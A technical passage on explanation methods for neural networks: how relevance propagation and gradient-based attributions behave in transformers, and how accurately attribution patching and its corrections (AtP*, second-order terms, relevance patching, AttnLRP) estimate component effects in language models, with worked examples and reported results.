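Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training a similar network, which answered 93.47 percent of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and saw no difference. When they changed the question instead, the heatmaps highlighted different objects.

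They attribute both results to the network's design. It divides the image into 8 × 8 positions, forms all 4,096 pairs of positions, and attaches a representation of the question to each pair. The question therefore affects the activations well before the final layers, and the activations determine how the z⁺-rule divides relevance. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without depending on the answer. If someone retrained only the last layers to answer "cube" whenever the network used to answer "sphere", the heatmap would stay the same.

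Arras and colleagues were right that these heatmaps locate the relevant object, which is what their benchmark measures. But the benchmark compares the heatmap only with the object in the question, so it doesn't test whether the heatmap would change if the network gave a different answer about that object.

### Choosing rules by their results

Whether a propagation rule works doesn't depend on how it was derived. Bach and colleagues proposed the αβ-rule before deep Taylor decomposition existed, and the theory later justified only the version with α = 1 and β = 0. In the supplement to their 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues found that the older rules gave sharper heatmaps than the deep Taylor rules and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. But the best values of α and β varied between networks, while the deep Taylor rules worked similarly on all of them without tuning.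 The 2017 tutorial recommends starting with the deep Taylor rules and, if the heatmaps are unsatisfactory, choosing other rules by pixel-flipping.

Newer tests also favour some of these rules, such as the γ-rule in *Playing the network backward*. This is a good reason to use the γ-rule on similar networks, but it doesn't confirm the Taylor argument, which also leads to much worse rules. Montavon and colleagues derive one in their supplement by searching for each neuron's root on the line between the input and the origin. Without biases, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

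## One-step linearization in transformers

Current language models are transformers, not plain ReLU networks. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of blocks, and each block adds its result to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A block contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons process each token separately. Normalization layers keep the numbers at a steady size.

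Much of the analysis of ReLU networks also applies to transformers. The scores depend on the reference point, and the average gradient along the path between two points gives the exact change in output. But unlike ReLU, most functions in a transformer are smooth, so second-order terms can correct part of the error. Transformers also aren't positively homogeneous, even without biases, so gradient times input need not sum to the output.

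### Normalization

The usual normalization layer, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Without it, doubling every xᵢ leaves every yᵢ unchanged, so any output that depends on x only through this layer satisfies f(tx) = f(x) for every positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives

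Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0.

Gradient times input therefore assigns a total of zero across the layer, whatever the output is.

A simpler layer shows how the scores cancel. It divides two numbers by their joint length, and the output is the first result:

f = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²).

At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The slopes are 0.128 and −0.096, and multiplying each by its input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. The second score is negative because raising x₂ increases the length, which shrinks the output. The scores sum to zero, which is correct in the sense that scaling up both inputs together doesn't change the output, but it doesn't help us divide the 0.6 between x₁ and x₂.

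In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated the fraction of relevance that survives when ε is present. It is ε / (variance + ε), or about 1 in 100,000 if the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001. They call this loss "relevance collapse".

The residual stream usually also has a path around each normalization layer, so the scores of the input tokens need not sum to zero, but they need not sum to the output either. Ali and colleagues compared the sum with the output for a transformer that judges film reviews and another that recognizes handwritten digits from a graph of image patches. The sums matched the outputs poorly, and for the digits they tended to fall as the output rose.

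### Attention

An attention head computes a weighted average of what the tokens contain. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Each score is the dot product of a query, computed from the token that receives the information, and a key, computed from the token that supplies it. The tokens therefore affect the result both through the contents being averaged and through the weights.

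Suppose an attention head reads two tokens whose contents, called values, are 10 and 0. The first token's score is a query of 2 times a key of 1, and the second token's score is 0. The weight on the first token is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, so the output is 8.8. Gradient times input assigns 8.8, the entire output, to the first token's value. But it also assigns 2.1 each to the query and the key, so the attributions total 13.0.

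Ali and colleagues prove that, for centred inputs, the excess is twice the covariance between the scores and the contents, multiplied by the gradient of the output. Our example isn't centred, but the formula still holds, with a covariance of 2.1. The excess can also be negative, so an explanation can give some heads too much relevance and others too little.

### Attribution patching

Researchers often want to know what a component inside a language model does, not just which tokens matter. Activation patching tests this directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing a single activation a with its value a′ from another prompt, and measuring how much an output measure M changes. For example, the first prompt may ask which country Barcelona is in, the second may ask the same about Beijing, and M may be the log-probability of "Spain".

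Each replacement needs its own run through the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate for each activation is

(a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the derivative taken at a. This is the first-order expansion again, applied to an internal activation. It needs no search for a root, because it explains the difference between two outputs and a second real prompt supplies the reference. It also has an advantage over heatmaps of photographs, which is that anyone can check an estimate by actually replacing the activation.

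The attention head from the previous example shows how large the error can be. We keep the key at 1 and replace only the query.

| Original query | Replacement | Actual change in output | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 10 | 0 | −5.0 | −0.005 |
| 0 | 10 | +5.0 | +25 |

With a query of 10, the weight on the first token is 0.99995. The softmax is saturated, like the alarm in the ReLU example, so a small change in the query hardly affects the weight. Replacing the query with 0 halves the weight, but a linear estimate from the gradient at 10 captures almost none of that drop. When the query goes from 0 to 10 instead, the starting gradient is steep and the estimated increase is five times too large, because the linear estimate keeps rising after the weight levels off near 1.

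### Finding important components

Kramár and colleagues tested whether attribution patching finds the components with the largest effects in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, replaced their activations one by one in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the most important components. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, which included replacing random sets or whole blocks of activations. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text.

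But it missed some important components, especially queries and keys. Many of these misses involved large changes in attention weights, as we would expect from saturation. The fix recomputes the softmax with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the second row of the table, the weight changes by −0.5 and the output's slope with respect to the weight is 10, so the corrected estimate is −5.0, which is exact here because the output is linear in the weight. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

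Attribution patching can also fail when a component has two opposing effects. Suppose it raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11 percent, the estimate is 10 − 9.99 = 0.01, one hundredth of the true effect.

To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. Their formula divides the sum by 11, so the estimate is about 0.92. This is close to the true effect by coincidence, but the component no longer looks unimportant. This repair takes one backward pass per layer. They call the version with both repairs AtP\*.

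The repairs aren't always worth the effort. Opposing effects rarely cancel on every prompt, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for MLP neurons when averaging this way. Neurons are easier to estimate because each one makes a small change, and using its value after the activation function avoids one nonlinearity. Kramár and colleagues expect whole layers to be harder.

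Their experiments measure only the ranking, so they don't show whether the estimated effects have the right size.

### The size of the errors

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors in estimated effects on 14 combinations of models and tasks. They averaged the errors for the five components with the largest actual effects and divided by the range of the actual effects. For plain attribution patching, the result was between 7 and 69 percent.

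The tasks included recalling facts, comparing numbers, and indirect object identification (IOI). In an IOI prompt, Michael and Jessica go to a bar, Michael gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Jessica". Fact recall produced the largest errors in every model that Zhang and Wang tested on it.

A second-order correction adds ½ · δᵀHδ to the first-order estimate, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. A program can compute this term with one extra backward pass, without constructing H. A multi-step version divides the path from a to a′ into shorter pieces and corrects each one. The table gives the errors in percent.

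| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The second-order term often helps, but it also relies on derivatives at one point, and in the third row it more than doubles the error. It wouldn't help much with our saturated head either, where it is −0.023 and would move the estimate only from −0.005 to −0.027. The actual change is −5.0.

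For facts, integrated gradients with ten steps along the path still had an error of 63.9 percent on Pythia-410M. With enough steps, the method should give the exact effect, so either ten steps are far too few or the estimates differ from the measured effects for some other reason. We therefore can't attribute all of the errors for facts to the linear approximation.

Zhang and Wang also found that the gradient changes mainly because of how the later layers respond. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750 percent.

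Attribution patching can still rank attention heads mostly correctly when its estimates of their effects have large errors. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2, it identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects, although its error for the top five was 18 percent. The head it missed, which detects repeated names, ranked 7th by actual effect but 27th by estimated effect, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small.

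### Changing the backward pass

Ali and colleagues proposed a simple fix for heatmaps. During the backward pass, they treat the attention weights and the divisor in each normalization layer as constants, and compute gradient times input as usual. The scores in the normalization example become 0.6 and 0, and those in the attention example become 8.8 for the value and 0 for the query and key. Each set now sums to its example's output.

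Holding the divisor constant can also improve attribution patching. If we replace (3, 4) with (−3, 4) in the normalization example, the output changes by −1.2. The ordinary gradient predicts −0.77, while the gradient with a constant divisor predicts the correct change because both inputs have length 5. If we replace (3, 4) with (6, 8), the output stays the same. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change, but the gradient with a constant divisor predicts a rise of 0.6. Holding the divisor constant therefore works best when activations change direction but not length, which Kramár and colleagues expect to be typical when researchers patch large components.

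Ali and colleagues tested their heatmaps with a reversed form of pixel-flipping, which starts with an empty input and adds the parts back in order, highest score first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher values are better.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
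| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| Constant divisor | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalization layers. On the digits, gradient times input did almost as well as the repaired version, even though the sums of its scores moved in the wrong direction. A heatmap can therefore violate conservation badly and still rank the parts of an input almost correctly.

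*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to attribution patching. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the factor (a′ − a) but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats the divisor in normalization layers as constant. For smooth activation functions, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, and where two signals multiply each other, it halves the relevance that each would get. Linear layers keep the ordinary gradient rule, including negative weights, so the proof that z⁺ heatmaps lose information about the class doesn't apply. Relevance patching takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

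The table shows how well the estimates correlated with the effects of actually replacing activations, over 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
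| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

For attention outputs, the plain gradient was already good in most models, with a correlation of at least 0.87 in six of the eight that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested. In GPT-2 Small, it was slightly better than relevance patching. Relevance patching improved the correlation most for MLP outputs. But Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, had mediocre correlations even with relevance patching. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right size.

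The second test was to find the internal features that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Relevance patching and ten-step integrated gradients found sets of features that preserved the model's performance about equally well.

### Explaining the attention weights

Scores computed with attention weights treated as constants can't show why a head attended to one token and not another. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) therefore passes relevance back to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's two main rules. When two signals multiply each other, each gets half of the relevance. At the softmax, the method uses gradient times input.

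With a query of 2, our head's output of 8.8 splits equally between the value and the attention weight, so each receives 4.4 of relevance. The softmax passes only about 1.0 of the attention weight's 4.4 back to the query and key, which share it equally, and the other 3.4 is lost. Arras and colleagues justify this loss by comparing it to the relevance that a bias absorbs, since a softmax still gives positive weights when all its inputs are zero.

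At a query of 10, the value receives an attribution of 5.0, but the query and key together receive only about 0.002, although they cause the head to give almost no weight to the second token. AttnLRP still uses the gradient at the one step that saturates, so, like attribution patching, it underestimates the effect of the query and key there.

AttnLRP, like the version by Ali and colleagues, amounts to multiplying the input by a gradient computed with modified backward rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes AttnLRP this way to explain the predictions of a transformer trained for forecasting.

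The published comparisons between these methods need some caution. Arras and colleagues report in their 2025 paper that AttnLRP, Ali and colleagues' version of LRP, and ALTI-Logit each came out best in the evaluation by their own inventors. ALTI-Logit adds up each layer's contributions to the output and also treats attention weights as constants. AttnLRP's evaluation included Ali and colleagues' method, but nobody had yet compared ALTI-Logit with either of them.

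Changing the backward pass can also make estimates worse. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which modifies the gradient to correct for the way a softmax redistributes attention. Its errors were larger than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, GIM's error was 30.6 percent and attribution patching's was 19.8 percent. GIM was designed to identify important connections between components, so this test doesn't show that it fails at that purpose.

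### Larger models

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied models with up to 32 billion parameters. They keep the ordinary gradient and correct its estimates afterwards. They measure a small representative sample of neurons exactly and add the median error to all the unmeasured estimates, because the errors of many neurons have the same sign on a single prompt. They use the rest of their 256 exact measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

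This reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent on Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18 percent on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, after exact measurements of only 1 percent of the neurons, the remaining errors added up to about 1 percent of the total size of the effects. But the sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

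To bring its error down to 1 percent of the total effect, plain attribution patching needed far more exact measurements on some tasks than on others. In Gemma-2-9B, where each tested layer has 14,336 neurons, measuring the 32 neurons with the largest estimates was enough for subject-verb agreement. The plain gradient was accurate enough for the rest, and this approach took about a third of the time of the correction method. IOI required 2,416 measurements per layer, and factual recall required 5,664, about 40 percent of the neurons.

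The errors on facts tend to recur from prompt to prompt, which makes them easier to correct in averages. Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference between the actual and estimated effects of some attention heads on a few prompts, then added it to the average estimates for new prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79 percent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the errors they measured weren't representative, because they had measured heads mainly where the estimates were large.
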